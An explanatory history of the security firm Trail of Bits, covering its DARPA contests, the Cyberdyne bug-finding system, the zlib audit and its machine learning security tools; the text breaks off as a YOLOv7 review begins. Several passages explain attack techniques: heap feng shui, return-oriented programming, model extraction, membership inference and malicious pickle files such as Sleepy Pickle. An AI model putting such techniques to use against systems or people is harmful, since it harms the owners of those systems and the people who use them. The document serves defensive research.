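# Trail of Bits: its founding, its DARPA work and its path into machine learning security

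## The founders, the firm and its first DARPA contracts, 2012 to 2014

Trail of Bits is a computer security research and consulting firm that Dan Guido, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov founded in New York in 2012. Its clients now include defence, technology, finance and blockchain organisations. Its engineers review clients' software for weaknesses, build tools that automate parts of that review, and do research for the US government, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military and runs public technical contests. Guido is still chief executive and Sotirov is co-CEO, according to *Security research should be a public good*, the firm's page about itself and its staff. The firm has more than 140 engineers, according to AI Council's speaker biography, *Dan Guido*.

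Most accounts of Trail of Bits' early years come from the firm or from Guido. They can be partly checked against DARPA's records and a few interviews from 2012.

### Vulnerabilities, audits and two ways to find a bug

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker make the software do something its owner did not intend. Firms like Trail of Bits sell security audits, in which outside experts spend a fixed time looking for vulnerabilities in a client's system and report what they find. Auditors read a great deal of code and also run tools. Two of the techniques these tools use, fuzzing and symbolic execution, recur throughout the firm's history.

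Fuzzing means running a program on very many altered inputs to see which ones make it crash. If a program reads four bytes as a whole number and crashes only on 1,234,567,890, a fuzzer that picks values at random has a chance of 1 in about 4.3 billion of finding the crash on each try, because four bytes can hold 2^32 different values. At a million tries a second, that takes a little over an hour on average. If the program read eight bytes instead of four, the same fuzzer would need more than half a million years.

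Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, x. When the tool reaches the line that compares x with 1,234,567,890, it follows both outcomes and records whether x must equal that number or differ from it in each case. A separate program called a constraint solver then computes a value of x that meets the condition for the crash. It finds this value immediately, and would do so just as quickly if x were eight bytes long. The tool then runs the program on that value to confirm that it crashes.

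Symbolic execution struggles with the number of paths through a program. A program with only 30 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a billion paths, and real programs have far more branches. Some flaws also depend on the order of events. Zhen Huang, a computer scientist at DePaul University, gives the example of use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. To find one, a symbolic execution tool has to reach the relevant sections of code and explore them in a particular order. Fuzzing runs the program without tracking paths, but it can miss anything behind a condition that random inputs rarely meet.

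### The three founders

Guido studied computer science at Polytechnic University, which New York University took over while he was there. He told Leising in *Q&A With Trail of Bits Co-Founder Dan Guido* that he introduced himself to the school's security club by hacking its website. Stackforce's *Dan Guido*, a copy of his own career profile, gives the dates of his early jobs. He worked at the Federal Reserve System from February 2009 to June 2010, first handling security incidents and then leading a threat intelligence team he had proposed, which gathered information about actual attacks. From July 2010 to December 2011 he worked at iSEC Partners, a security consultancy, as its first hire in New York. An NYU biography confirms both jobs. While holding them, he also taught a course on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities at NYU-Poly, as the merged engineering school was then called, and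 the school gave him the title of Hacker in Residence.

Sotirov had worked at the software companies Determina and VMware and was known for attacking web browsers. He found the "ANI" bug of 2007, a flaw in how Windows processed animated cursors that a malicious web page could exploit. He also devised a technique he named Heap Feng Shui, in which a web page runs a script that requests and releases blocks of memory in a chosen order, so that the block the attacker can overrun ends up next to data worth overwriting. In 2008 he presented ways to bypass the memory protections in Windows Vista. That December he and a group of researchers and cryptographers used a weakness in MD5, a function for fingerprinting data, to create a fake certificate authority. Browsers rely on certificate authorities to confirm that websites are genuine.

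Dai Zovi had worked for the most employers of the founders. InformIT's *Dino Dai Zovi* lists him on a red team (staff who attack a system to test it) at Sandia, a US government laboratory, then at the consultancy @stake, Bloomberg and Matasano Security. He is best known, according to RSA Conference's *Dino Dai Zovi*, for winning the first Pwn2Own, an annual hacking competition, in 2007. His research ranged from attacks on wireless devices to rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), and Black Hat's *Dino Dai Zovi* credits him as co-author of handbooks on hacking Macs and iPhones.

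He and Sotirov already knew each other well. In 2007, after talking about Sotirov's cursor bug and a flaw Dai Zovi had found in Apple's QuickTime player, they started the Pwnie Awards, which honour the year's best security research and mock its worst failures.

The name Trail of Bits is older than the company founded in 2012, and it probably came from Dai Zovi. He signed *Apple iOS 4 Security Evaluation* as "Principal, Trail of Bits LLC", and Apple replaced iOS 4 in October 2011. A talk he gave in August 2011 also appeared on the blog that the firm later used. The simplest explanation is that he had been consulting under that name and the three founders kept it.

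Dai Zovi left Trail of Bits sometime after February 2012, when Guido was still announcing joint talks with him, and before he became head of mobile security at the payments company Square. By October 2017 he had held that job and moved on to the start-up Capsule8, according to O'Reilly's *Dino Dai Zovi*, which omits Trail of Bits from its list of his earlier leadership posts.

### The founding idea, in 2012 and now

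In February 2012, Guido explained the new firm's purpose in *Dangerous Things #1*, an interview on the blog of Rapid7, another security company. He argued that no organisation can fix all its vulnerabilities, so each should find out how attackers have broken into similar organisations and make those attacks less effective in ways it can measure.

This rested on a claim about economics, that "Attackers are resource-constrained too." A criminal group that infects computers in bulk has to settle into a routine, and a defender who knows the routine can break it at its weakest step. Guido pointed out that Windows malware used only a few places to restart itself after a reboot, usually with unsigned files and often with random names, so ordinary administration tools could find it. Bulk malware also relied on old vulnerabilities and unreliable attack code, which simple memory protections could stop.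 His first piece of advice to a company was to work through how the intruders who had got into Google, RSA and Sony would have fared against its own defences. He thought companies wasted enormous effort on patching everything, because nobody could show that the work had any effect on attackers.

A defence built on past attacks should do worse against opponents who invent new ones. Guido replied that he had mainly used the method against such opponents, the skilled and persistent intruders the industry calls APT groups. He had picked bulk malware for his public talks because data about it was plentiful and it was "an easy threat to beat up on". This is his own account, and the interview contains no results from those earlier cases.

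Trail of Bits now gives a different account of its founding. It writes that it launched because the security industry had a "knowledge-hoarding problem", with companies competing on secrecy while the same vulnerabilities kept turning up everywhere. The remedy was to solve each problem once, build a tool and release it.

These are answers to different questions. In 2012 Guido was talking about how defenders should spend their money, and he set the firm apart from those that tried to "broadly address software vulnerability". In the present version, the firm exists to solve the problem of recurring vulnerabilities. Some evidence from the time supports the newer story. In April 2012 Fisher interviewed Guido, in *Dan Guido on Attacker Math and Exploit Intelligence*, about the company's plan to defend businesses against targeted attacks and about a new initiative to share security knowledge more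 widely. In 2014 Trail of Bits put a free course for hacking competitions online and opened the source code of McSema, its framework for translating machine code into a form that is easier to analyse. But Guido also told Rapid7 that the firm was "entirely focused on product development" and would announce nothing until it had something to ship. The firm shared knowledge from early on, but the claim that it was founded for that purpose looks like a later addition.

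### Cyber Fast Track

The firm got its first DARPA money from Cyber Fast Track, a programme well suited to a company of three. Peiter Zatko, a hacker better known as Mudge, joined DARPA as a programme manager in 2010 and announced the programme in 2011. He had been the most prominent member of the L0pht, a group that testified to the US Senate in 1998 about the weakness of the internet. DARPA's usual contracting process was so slow and complicated that individuals and small companies could hardly take part. Cyber Fast Track offered them small contracts for short projects, and DARPA took an average of seven days from receiving a proposal to funding it.

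DARPA's *Cyber Fast Track (CFT)*, a catalogue of the funded work, reports that the programme received 550 proposals and awarded 135 contracts between August 2011 and April 2013. People or companies that had never worked with the government submitted 90% of the proposals. The projects ranged from a study of the computers inside cars by Charlie Miller, a researcher known for hacking Apple devices, to Great Scott Gadgets' HackRF, a cheap radio that software can reconfigure for almost any wireless technology.

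DARPA's catalogue lists Trail of Bits three times, which supports the claim in the firm's *Security work that outlasts the engagement* that it won three Cyber Fast Track proposals. The firm dates all three to its first year. DARPA doesn't date individual contracts, but given when the programme closed, they are unlikely to be much later. The funded organisations wrote the catalogue's project descriptions, so it is good evidence that the contracts existed but weaker evidence of how well the tools worked.

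One project measured how easily an attacker could reuse a program's own code to attack it. Modern systems often refuse to run code that an intruder has inserted as data, so attackers instead string together short fragments of code already in the program, a method known as return-oriented programming. The Trail of Bits system scored a set of program modules on how reusable their code was. It used concolic execution, a variant of symbolic execution that runs the program on a real input while recording, in symbols, the conditions that input meets. This was close to what Guido had been arguing, since the score estimates how hard an attack will be.

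Another project looked for flaws in the lifespan of objects, the blocks of memory that a program requests, uses and releases. The description matches PointsTo, a tool that the firm made for Cyber Fast Track, according to Trail of Bits' *The Problem with Dynamic Program Analysis* (2016). PointsTo reads source code without running it. At each point in the program, it classifies every object as allocated, freed or possibly freed, depending on whether any path to that point releases the object. Trail of Bits' *Published Research* describes this scheme. Suppose a program releases a customer record only when a rare network error occurs, and then tries to print the record anyway. Ordinary tests may pass because they never trigger the error. PointsTo checks the rare path too and reports the problem.

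The third was MAST (Mobile Application Security Transforms), which protected iPhone apps against reverse engineering. It was built into LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and scrambled a program's code during compilation. In *ReMASTering Applications by Obfuscating during Compilation* (2014), the firm said it had taken some of its ideas from malware written by governments, thanked Zatko, and said the project would not have been possible without DARPA.

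The later use of these tools does not fit easily with the present founding story. Public money had paid for both MAST and PointsTo, and the firm used both commercially. By August 2014 companies could license MAST as a commercial product, and in 2016 the firm still described PointsTo as one of the "internal tools" that its consultants used to review clients' software. PointsTo also took the firm into hunting for vulnerabilities in source code, which Guido had not put at the centre of the company in 2012.

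### The shutdown, the money and the first ten hires

Trail of Bits' reliance on government work left it without revenue when the government shut down. Guido later discussed this on a podcast, *The Archive*, and the chapter list in CEOInterviews' *Dan Guido on blockchain security* includes "Government shutdown, losing all revenue, and surviving with 1 paycheck". The list gives no date, but the federal government shut down for 16 days in October 2013 and not again until January 2018. The chapter directly follows one about starting the company, so 2013 is much more likely. Cyber Fast Track had stopped making awards by then, so the lost income must have come from contracts that were still running or from other government work.

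If the heading is literally accurate, Trail of Bits had no paying private customers at that moment, though it did have some in its early years. iTnews' *App detects compromised, jailbroken iOS devices* reported that the firm had built iVerify, an app that checks whether someone has tampered with an iPhone, for a client that was about to let staff use their own phones at work. Guido said the client liked it, but developing it further would take a lot of resources and he needed to gauge whether anyone else was interested.

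That remark suggests a company short of capital. Guido told Leising that he had started out "performing services with like two other guys", and that offering to hack things for money was the easy part. He mentioned no outside investors, which fits a firm that grew on its fees and contracts but doesn't prove there were none. His account also differs a little from what he said in 2012, when he described products as the whole business.

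In 2014 Trail of Bits released Javelin, its first product for large companies. Javelin simulated attacks on a company's network so that the company could measure its defences, putting into practice the argument Guido had made in 2012. That June, DARPA chose the firm as one of seven teams it would pay to compete in its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated security systems (Trail of Bits, *Dear DARPA*, 2014). On 15 July the firm announced that it had hired Nicholas DePetrillo, a specialist in mobile phone security, which brought the number of employees to 13 (Trail of Bits, press release, 2014).

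## Cyberdyne and the Cyber Grand Challenge, 2014 to 2018

The Cyber Grand Challenge was DARPA's machine-only version of capture the flag, a game in which security experts compete to find and fix flaws in software written for the event. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, which finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help, and DARPA disqualified any team that intervened during play. Trail of Bits named its system Cyberdyne, after the corporation in the *Terminator* films.

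DARPA agreed to fund seven teams in the Cyber Grand Challenge: For All Secure, GrammaTech, Lekkertech, SIFT, SRI, the University of California, Berkeley, and Trail of Bits (DARPA, 2014). It paid part of their costs until a qualifying event in June 2015, and the other teams funded themselves. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*, 104 teams registered and 28 got through two dry runs to the qualifier. The top seven would compete in a final in August 2016 for a first prize of $2 million. *SoK* (2026) calls DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which Trail of Bits entered with a system called Buttercup, a "spiritual successor" to the contest.

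### The scoring rule

At the qualifier, each system had 24 hours to work on 131 programs it had never seen. DARPA supplied them as machine code, without source code, and each contained at least one deliberate vulnerability. For each program, a system could submit a patched version and an input that crashed the original. The organisers Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explained how they turned these into a score:

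score = availability × security × evaluation

Evaluation was 2 if the crashing input worked and 1 otherwise. Security was 0 if the patch stopped none of the organisers' own attacks. If it stopped at least one, security was between 1 and 2, depending on how well the patch held up against the organisers and rival teams. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two marks, one for the functional tests the patched program still passed and one for its performance. The three values were multiplied, so a system that found every flaw but patched none scored zero. A perfect entry earned 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 points, so the most a team could score was 524.

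The performance mark depended on the worst of three measurements: extra memory, extra processor time, and a quarter of the extra file size. Overhead of up to 10% did not lower the mark. Beyond that, the mark fell steeply, reaching zero at 100%. A patched program that needed twice the processor time therefore scored zero, however secure it was.

### How Cyberdyne found bugs

Cyberdyne used a genetic algorithm, which altered and combined program inputs and kept those that made the program run code no earlier input had reached. A crash proved that the program had a flaw. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (2018), by the firm's engineers Goodman and Dinaburg, described four parts that passed inputs to one another.

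The first was GRR, a fuzzer built for speed. It ran a program once on a starting input and recorded how the program read it. Then it changed the recording at one of three scales: the bytes taken in by one or more consecutive reads, a whole line, or the entire input. GRR translated the contest programs from 32-bit machine code into 64-bit code, adding instructions that recorded which parts ran. It stored the translation for reuse, because a contest needs billions of runs. It also took a snapshot of each program just before the program first read input, so it never had to repeat the start-up code.

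One GRR process did about a million runs an hour, so guessing the four-byte number in the earlier example would take it about six months on average. Cyberdyne handled such checks with PySymEmu, a symbolic executor that worked directly on machine code. Trail of Bits' *A fuzzer and a symbolic executor walk into a cloud* (2016) calls GRR the brawn and PySymEmu the brains.

PySymEmu faced the usual problem of having too many paths to explore. Its engineers partly avoided this by starting it from a GRR snapshot deep inside a program instead of at the beginning. They also had it write out a new input every time the analysis split in two, without waiting for the program to finish, which gave GRR a steady supply of new inputs. Their rule for choosing which path to explore next was cruder. They had arrived at it by trial and error, and it ranked paths by measures such as how much input they had read.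 PySymEmu sometimes picked from the five lowest-ranked paths in case the ranking was wrong for a particular program.

Artem Dinaburg's *New Perspectives on Automated Vulnerability Discovery* gives a small example of why the two tools had to be combined. A program first checks for one particular number, then checks whether two parts of the input have the same hash, a fingerprint computed from data. The first check is hard for a fuzzer and easy for a symbolic executor, while the second is easy for a fuzzer and hard for a symbolic executor. Neither tool alone would easily reach a bug behind both checks. If the symbolic executor finds an input that passes the first check and hands it to the fuzzer, the fuzzer can work on the second.

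The third part, the "minset", selected which inputs to keep. For every branch in the code, it recorded where the branch was, where it led, and which branch had come before it. An input that produced a new combination went into the set, and the other parts worked from that set. The engineers could make this record less precise, so that it missed some new combinations. A very imprecise record kept the set small, which gave each input more processor time. The engineers needed such a record to find most shallow bugs in the first 30 minutes of fuzzing, but they needed a precise one to find deeper bugs.

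The last part was the mixer, which spliced inputs together. Goodman and Dinaburg imagine a program that asks for a player's name and then presents a maze. Solving the maze leads to a high-score screen, where an overly long name triggers a bug. One input might solve the maze with a short name, while another has a long name but fails to solve the maze. Each reaches code that the other doesn't, so the minset keeps both, and the mixer can combine the long name with the winning moves. The firm's 2015 description of the system doesn't mention a mixer, so the firm probably added it later.

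### Patching with McSema

To patch a program, Cyberdyne used McSema to translate the program's machine code into the intermediate code used by LLVM, the set of compiler components on which the firm had built MAST. It then added checks that shut the program down before an invalid memory access, and turned the result back into machine code.

Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes the firm's two ways of deciding where to put the checks. Bug-based patching added checks around the place where Cyberdyne had found a flaw. Generic patching added a check to every memory access except those it could prove safe. The generic patches were slightly slower, but they also stopped bugs that Cyberdyne had not found, and the firm used only generic patches at the qualifier.

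This was risky under DARPA's rule. The organisers wanted systems to fix particular flaws rather than harden whole programs, and Price and colleagues had designed the availability score partly to penalise the memory and processor time that general hardening uses.

### The qualifier, June 2015

The qualifier began at noon Eastern time on 3 June 2015. Trail of Bits had prepared for a thousand programs and the failure of an entire Amazon data-centre region. It therefore rented 297 large machines, though 17 would have been enough, and ran three copies of Cyberdyne in different parts of the United States.

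Cyberdyne found bugs in 65 of the 131 programs and patched 94. Of the patched programs, 56 kept all their functions, 30 kept some and 8 no longer worked. The firm suspected that faults in McSema's translation caused these problems. It called the bug count impressive because it had "started with nothing" while several rivals already had bug-finding systems. That was an exaggeration, because the firm already had McSema and, according to Goodman and Dinaburg, PySymEmu was older than Cyberdyne.

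Trail of Bits calculated a score of 106 for Cyberdyne, which would have placed it second. DARPA's official score of 21.36 placed it ninth, and only seven teams advanced. Three other funded teams, Lekkertech, SIFT and SRI, also missed the final.

The difference came from how slowly the patched programs ran:

| Median overhead of patched programs | Processor time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's own tests, worst patching method | 33% | 69% |
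| Official measurement | 76% | 28% |

Memory looked like the bigger problem in the firm's tests, so its engineers reduced memory use in a way that took more processor time. This made the official result worse. If the performance score had fallen in a straight line between 10% and 100% overhead, a program with 76% overhead would have kept about 27% of its points. The real curve fell faster, and the firm's official total was about 20% of its own estimate, so slow patches can explain nearly all of the loss.

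Trail of Bits mostly blamed its own priorities. DARPA had held scored practice events in December 2014 and April 2015, where teams could test against the official measurements, but the firm's patching did not fully work until after the second. The organisers also deserve some of the blame, because they never clearly stated how they would measure processor time. This was partly to stop teams gaming the score, but Price and colleagues later admitted that it led some competitors to model performance incorrectly.

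### Deep Red and the 2016 final

Trail of Bits' own team did not reach the final. The rules let teams combine after the qualifier, and the firm publicly looked for a partner. Deep Red, a team of Raytheon engineers that had qualified without DARPA funding, used Cyberdyne in the final. According to Goodman and Dinaburg, a faster and more accurate version of Cyberdyne was a key part of how Deep Red found bugs.

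Deep Red's system, Rubeus, came fourth of seven. In its announcement, DARPA (2016) ranked only the three prize winners, Mayhem, Xandra and Mechanical Phish, and listed Rubeus among the other four. The fourth place comes from *A League of Extraordinary Machines* by Davidson, who worked on Xandra. Davidson ranks Rubeus third for attack and defence and fourth for availability. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) also placed it fourth, with 251,759 points, using data DARPA released.

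In that analysis, a system that did nothing would have scored about 258,500 and come third. Teams in the final lost security points only when a rival broke into a program, and rivals did so with only 20 of the 82 sets of programs. Patching took a program out of service for a round and could leave it slow or broken. The estimate may be somewhat high, because some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against unpatched ones.

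Rubeus missed third place, worth $750,000, by 2,693 points. It lost more than that in three of the final's 96 rounds. In rounds 27, 28 and 29 it scored 744, 1,002 and 1,353, which is 5,301 points fewer in total than an idle system would have scored. Most rounds had 15 sets of programs, and a team whose programs all ran perfectly would score at least 1,500 in such a round even if rivals had broken into every one, so many of Rubeus's programs must have been down or running badly. Faulty patches are a likely cause, though one team's attacks also tied up its rivals' processors. Either way, Rubeus lost these points on availability, not on bug-finding, which was Cyberdyne's part of the work.

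### The claim to second place

Xandra came second in 2016, although Trail of Bits' website says that the firm "ranked 2nd" that year. The firm's earlier accounts, a 2015 post and a 2018 article by its engineers, say only that Cyberdyne found the second-largest number of bugs in the qualifier.

The post's text ranks Cyberdyne second for bugs found, but the written description of its chart ranks it ninth, with the same 65 bugs. The text is almost certainly right, because Dinaburg showed the counts for the top ten teams as 77, 65, 57, 57, 44, 39, 23, 12, 12 and 9, with Cyberdyne at 65. *Driller* (2016), an independent research paper, confirms that the leading team crashed 77 programs and says this was significantly more than any other team.

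The error probably arose because the firm drew its charts from a DARPA spreadsheet that identified it only by its overall position, as the "ninth place team". A second chart in the post has the same problem. The text ranks the firm's patches fourth for security, but the description says ninth.

### Auditing zlib

The firm's next test was on software in everyday use. In August 2016 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, paid the firm to audit zlib, a compression library used in a wide range of programs. Mozilla paid 20% of the firm's normal price, according to Trail of Bits' *Automated Code Audit's First Customer* (2016), and the firm believed this was the first paid security audit by a cyber reasoning system.

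Cyberdyne tested four of zlib's functions, two that compress and decompress data in memory and two that read and write compressed files. It tested each function for two weeks on a 48-core machine and found no memory-safety bugs, the class of flaw it was built to find. Dinaburg and Cuoq (2016) concluded in *Zlib Automated Security Assessment* that the tested code was "highly unlikely" to contain any.

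How much that is worth depends on how much of the code Cyberdyne reached:

| File | Main purpose | Lines run | Branches run |
|---|---|---|---|
| inftrees.c | building decompression tables | 98.3% | 93.7% |
| trees.c | encoding compressed data | 93.6% | 89.4% |
| inffast.c | fast decompression | 83.8% | 75.7% |
| inflate.c | general decompression | 75.3% | 65.9% |
| gzread.c | reading compressed files | 50.7% | 38.6% |
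| deflate.c | controlling compression | 44.0% | 30.7% |
| gzwrite.c | writing compressed files | 40.5% | 24.7% |
| infback.c | alternative way to decompress | 0% | 0% |

The high figures for inftrees.c and trees.c are reassuring, because researchers had found earlier zlib vulnerabilities in that code. Much of deflate.c runs only when a program changes the compression settings, and the audit used the defaults. No test called anything in infback.c.

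Dinaburg and Cuoq wrote that this coverage compared very favourably with that of zlib's own handwritten tests. That is true for compression, which the handwritten tests hardly touched, but those tests did better on decompression, reaching 98.6% of the lines in inflate.c and every line in inffast.c, inftrees.c and infback.c. A much later audit by 7ASecurity (2026), which took 32 working days and included manual review, found a flaw in infback.c, where the coverage Dinaburg and Cuoq described had a gap. The findings that sam (2026) posted to a security mailing list include this flaw, a low-severity buffer overrun in inflateBack, the file's main function. The audit examined a later version of zlib, so the flaw may not have existed in 2016.

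The 2016 audit of zlib reported five problems, one of medium severity and four low. All were cases of undefined behaviour, meaning code whose result the C language standard doesn't specify. They caused no faults at the time, but a future compiler could turn them into real bugs. The auditors found them using a compiler, human review and a tool from TrustInSoft, a French firm that worked on the audit. Cyberdyne contributed indirectly, by generating inputs that the tool used to check zlib's behaviour, according to TrustInSoft's *Auditing zlib* (2016).

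Trail of Bits advertised the result more boldly, writing that the two systems together had "found more vulnerabilities for a fraction of the cost" of a human audit, although there was no human audit to compare it with. The 2018 article understated the result, saying that nobody had reported a vulnerability in the tested version of zlib. Meissner had listed all five findings in *CVE Request* in December 2016 and asked for entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. By then zlib's developers had fixed four. Mark Adler, zlib's co-author, refused to change the fifth because the code's speed depended on it.

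People also did more of the work than the word "automated" suggests. Two consultants spent five days on the audit. Cyberdyne could not call a library's functions by itself, so someone had to write a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to the code, for each of the four. A library with many functions needs many harnesses, and writing good ones takes a thorough understanding of the code.

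Engineers also had to rebuild software for Cyberdyne. Goodman and Dinaburg later explained that the firm had left Cyberdyne on DECREE, the simplified operating system DARPA had made for the contest, and adapted Linux programs to run there. The audit report had instead said that the firm extended Cyberdyne to work on Linux programs. Adapting a program required its source code, which Cyberdyne had not needed in the contest. Engineers had to find all the program's dependencies, disable features such as threading, and supply substitutes for the Linux functions that DECREE lacked. Programs that relied on graphics or shared memory could not be adapted.

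### What the firm released

Trail of Bits built GRR for the contest and later released it as open source. McSema was already public, and PySymEmu became available under the name Manticore. The 2018 article links to the code for all three but not for the mixer, the minset or the software that ran the parts together, so outsiders got Cyberdyne's main tools but not the complete system.

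## Auditing machine learning systems, from about 2019 to 2026

Cyberdyne looked for mistakes in code. A machine learning system also contains a model, whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than instructions a programmer wrote. In March 2023, Trail of Bits opened a practice for assessing such systems and called the work AI/ML assurance. The firm said in its launch announcement, *We need a new way to measure AI security*, that the practice built on its earlier machine learning work, but did not say when that work began.

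*Multi-Party Computation on Machine Learning* (October 2019) is the oldest machine learning post that Trail of Bits lists on its blog. In it, an intern described a tool that lets three organisations train a model on their combined data without showing the data to one another. Each organisation splits its numbers into random-looking shares. To hide the number 11, for example, it can keep 40 and send 21 and 36 to the other two. The shares add up to 97, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 43, and no two of them reveal the secret. The tool protected data during training but did not test models for weaknesses, so the post is weak evidence that the auditing work started in 2019.

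Trail of Bits released its first tool for attacking models in 2020 and one for inspecting model files in 2021. It opened its machine learning practice in March 2023, and the earliest machine learning audit it has made public dates from the same month. It is therefore better to date the research from 2020 and the business from 2023.

### PrivacyRaven

PrivacyRaven, a 2020 tool, tests how much an outsider can learn about a model just by using it. Suha Hussain built it as a summer internship project. Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven Has Left the Nest* (2020) gives the example of a medical system that examines a brain scan and answers only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the patient has a bleed. PrivacyRaven simulates an attacker who sees only those answers.

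PrivacyRaven's main attack copies a model by sending it made-up or public inputs and training a substitute on the answers. An attacker who wants to stop paying for each query needs a copy that is usually right, while one preparing further attacks needs a copy that agrees with the original even when the original is wrong. PrivacyRaven therefore reports both accuracy and agreement. In the post's sample output, the copy is 80% accurate and agrees with the original on 900 of 1,000 inputs.

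A second attack tests whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data. PrivacyRaven copies the model, measures how easily small changes to an input change the copy's answer, and trains another model to predict from the results whether the input was in the training data. This can work because a model's answers are often harder to change on examples it was trained on. A third attack, meant to reconstruct the training data, was unfinished at release.

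The firm called these analyses worst-case because the simulated attacker has so little information, which is the worst case for the attacker rather than the defender. An attacker with more access will probably succeed wherever PrivacyRaven does, and might also succeed where it fails.

### Pickle files and Fickling

People share trained models as files, and many of these are pickles, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle is a list of instructions that the loader carries out to rebuild the saved object. For a short list of numbers, the instructions amount to "make an empty list, take 1, take 2, add them to the list". The instructions can't loop, make decisions or do arithmetic, but one can import any Python module and another can call a function from it. Opening a pickle can therefore run whatever code its author chose, and the object may still load normally, so the user may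 notice nothing.

Python's documentation warned that loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) applied the warning to machine learning, where people routinely download pickled models from strangers, and introduced Fickling, a tool for examining pickles. Fickling interprets a pickle's instructions symbolically, without running them, and prints an equivalent Python program for a person to read. It also flags calls that are almost certainly malicious. If it finds none, it warns that the file may still be unsafe.

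In January 2021 the firm reported its concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. They said they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from. The firm thought this was not enough. Three years later, Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) still described the risk as "far from resolved". In June 2024 the firm described an attack called Sleepy Pickle, in which a pickle file tampers with the model as it loads. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) explains that this harms the people who use the model as well as the organisation that runs it.

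Scanning files for known attacks is an incomplete defence. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reported three critical flaws in PickleScan, a popular scanner, that let malicious models get past it. Fickling now includes a scanner that checks files against a list of what it allows, so it doesn't have to recognise each new attack. Trail of Bits still maintains Fickling and released a new version in May 2026, according to its *Fickling* (2026).

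### Did DARPA's programmes lead here?

Between its two DARPA contests, the firm worked on several of the agency's research programmes. Cyber Fault-Tolerant Attack Recovery (CFAR) aimed to protect software automatically, even against undiscovered bugs. SafeDocs aimed to generate a safe subset of any file format and a verified parser to read it. In SIEVE, the firm and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University worked on zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a researcher prove that a vulnerability exists without revealing how to exploit it. Trail of Bits also lists under DARPA a study of blockchains and research on "weird machines", unintended ways to make a program carry out an attacker's computation.

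The file-format research is the most likely source of the thinking behind Fickling. Both start from the idea that a file can make the program reading it do something unexpected, and the Fickling launch post mentions weird machines. But there is no evidence that DARPA paid for the tool. The launch post does not credit a DARPA programme, and the firm does not group it with its DARPA posts.

Michael Brown, a principal researcher in the new practice, is a clearer link. He had led DARPA and US Navy research programmes, some of which produced AI-driven security tools, according to the biographies in Brown and Khlaaf's response to a White House request for advice. That work used AI to secure software, though, which is a different job from auditing AI.

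### The safetensors audit

The safetensors file format avoids the pickle problem by holding only data. It stores tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, ordered an audit of the format together with the AI organisations EleutherAI and Stability AI, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The review took two weeks, according to Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023).

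The auditors reported ten problems, none rated high severity. They rated three medium, three low and three informational, and left one unrated. Nine of the ten concerned how the library checked data. In one, the library did not properly compare the file's header, which describes the tensors, with the size of the data that followed. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) explains that an attacker could add other material to create a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once, which two programs might then read as different things.

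The three organisations decided to make safetensors their default because of the result. EleutherAI announced in its headline that the format "is safe", which is a stronger claim than a two-week review can justify. Still, the format was a large improvement on pickle, which can run code by design.

### Khlaaf's method

Heidy Khlaaf, the practice's engineering director, came from safety engineering and had worked on systems including drones and nuclear power plants. Safety engineers try to prevent a system from harming people, even when it works as intended, whereas security engineers protect it from attackers. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf argued that AI developers had confused safety with alignment, or making a system's goals match human values. She considered alignment a design requirement, and a system can meet its requirements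 and still hurt someone.

Khlaaf's method starts with an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The term comes from self-driving cars, since a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. She extended it to other AI systems under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem could arise, protected characteristics such as race or age, and assets such as data or money.

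Assessors go through the combinations and write down what could go wrong. They rate each hazard from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) for severity and from A (frequent) to E (improbable) for likelihood. They then propose safeguards, rate the hazards again, and repeat until no unacceptable risk remains.

Khlaaf's worked example is a skin cancer classifier whose training data does not properly represent some groups of patients. It is used on non-white skin and misses a cancer or calls it benign. She rated this hazard 2B, critical and probable. But her definition of a catastrophic hazard includes death, and a missed skin cancer can kill, so 1B would be at least as reasonable. The "probable" rating is also a judgement. The method gives assessors a systematic way to look for hazards, but Khlaaf left estimating their likelihood outside the paper and called the probability of AI failures an open problem.

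Khlaaf's main objection was to audits that measure a system's general properties without defining its use. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can assess all the risks, and she thought it unproductive to insist on trying before assessing particular uses. She pointed out that aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, comments sent to a US government agency in 2023, she added that an audit should test a claim for which someone can be held accountable. A benchmark score can be evidence for such a claim but can't replace it.

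Other researchers start from the model. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) proposed measuring the risks of an existing model, much as a home inspector examines a finished house. Their approach suits a buyer choosing between models they did not build, and the buyer can apply the same measurements to each. It has the weakness Khlaaf later identified, that a good score may have little to do with the buyer's intended use.

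Khlaaf accepted that tests of a model's capabilities might have to come before a risk assessment, though she wanted them tied to particular applications. She told the agency that a risk assessment assumes some knowledge of what a system can do and how it fails, and that nobody yet fully understood this for large language models. Her team worked on capability testing for the UK government's AI Taskforce and, according to Trail of Bits, created a framework for evaluating how much language models could help with hacking.

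### The YOLOv7 audit

In May 2023 the firm began reviewing YOLOv7, free software that finds objects in images, though no client had asked it to. Two engineers worked out how an attacker might get in, and two others reviewed the code. Each pair spent two engineer-weeks.

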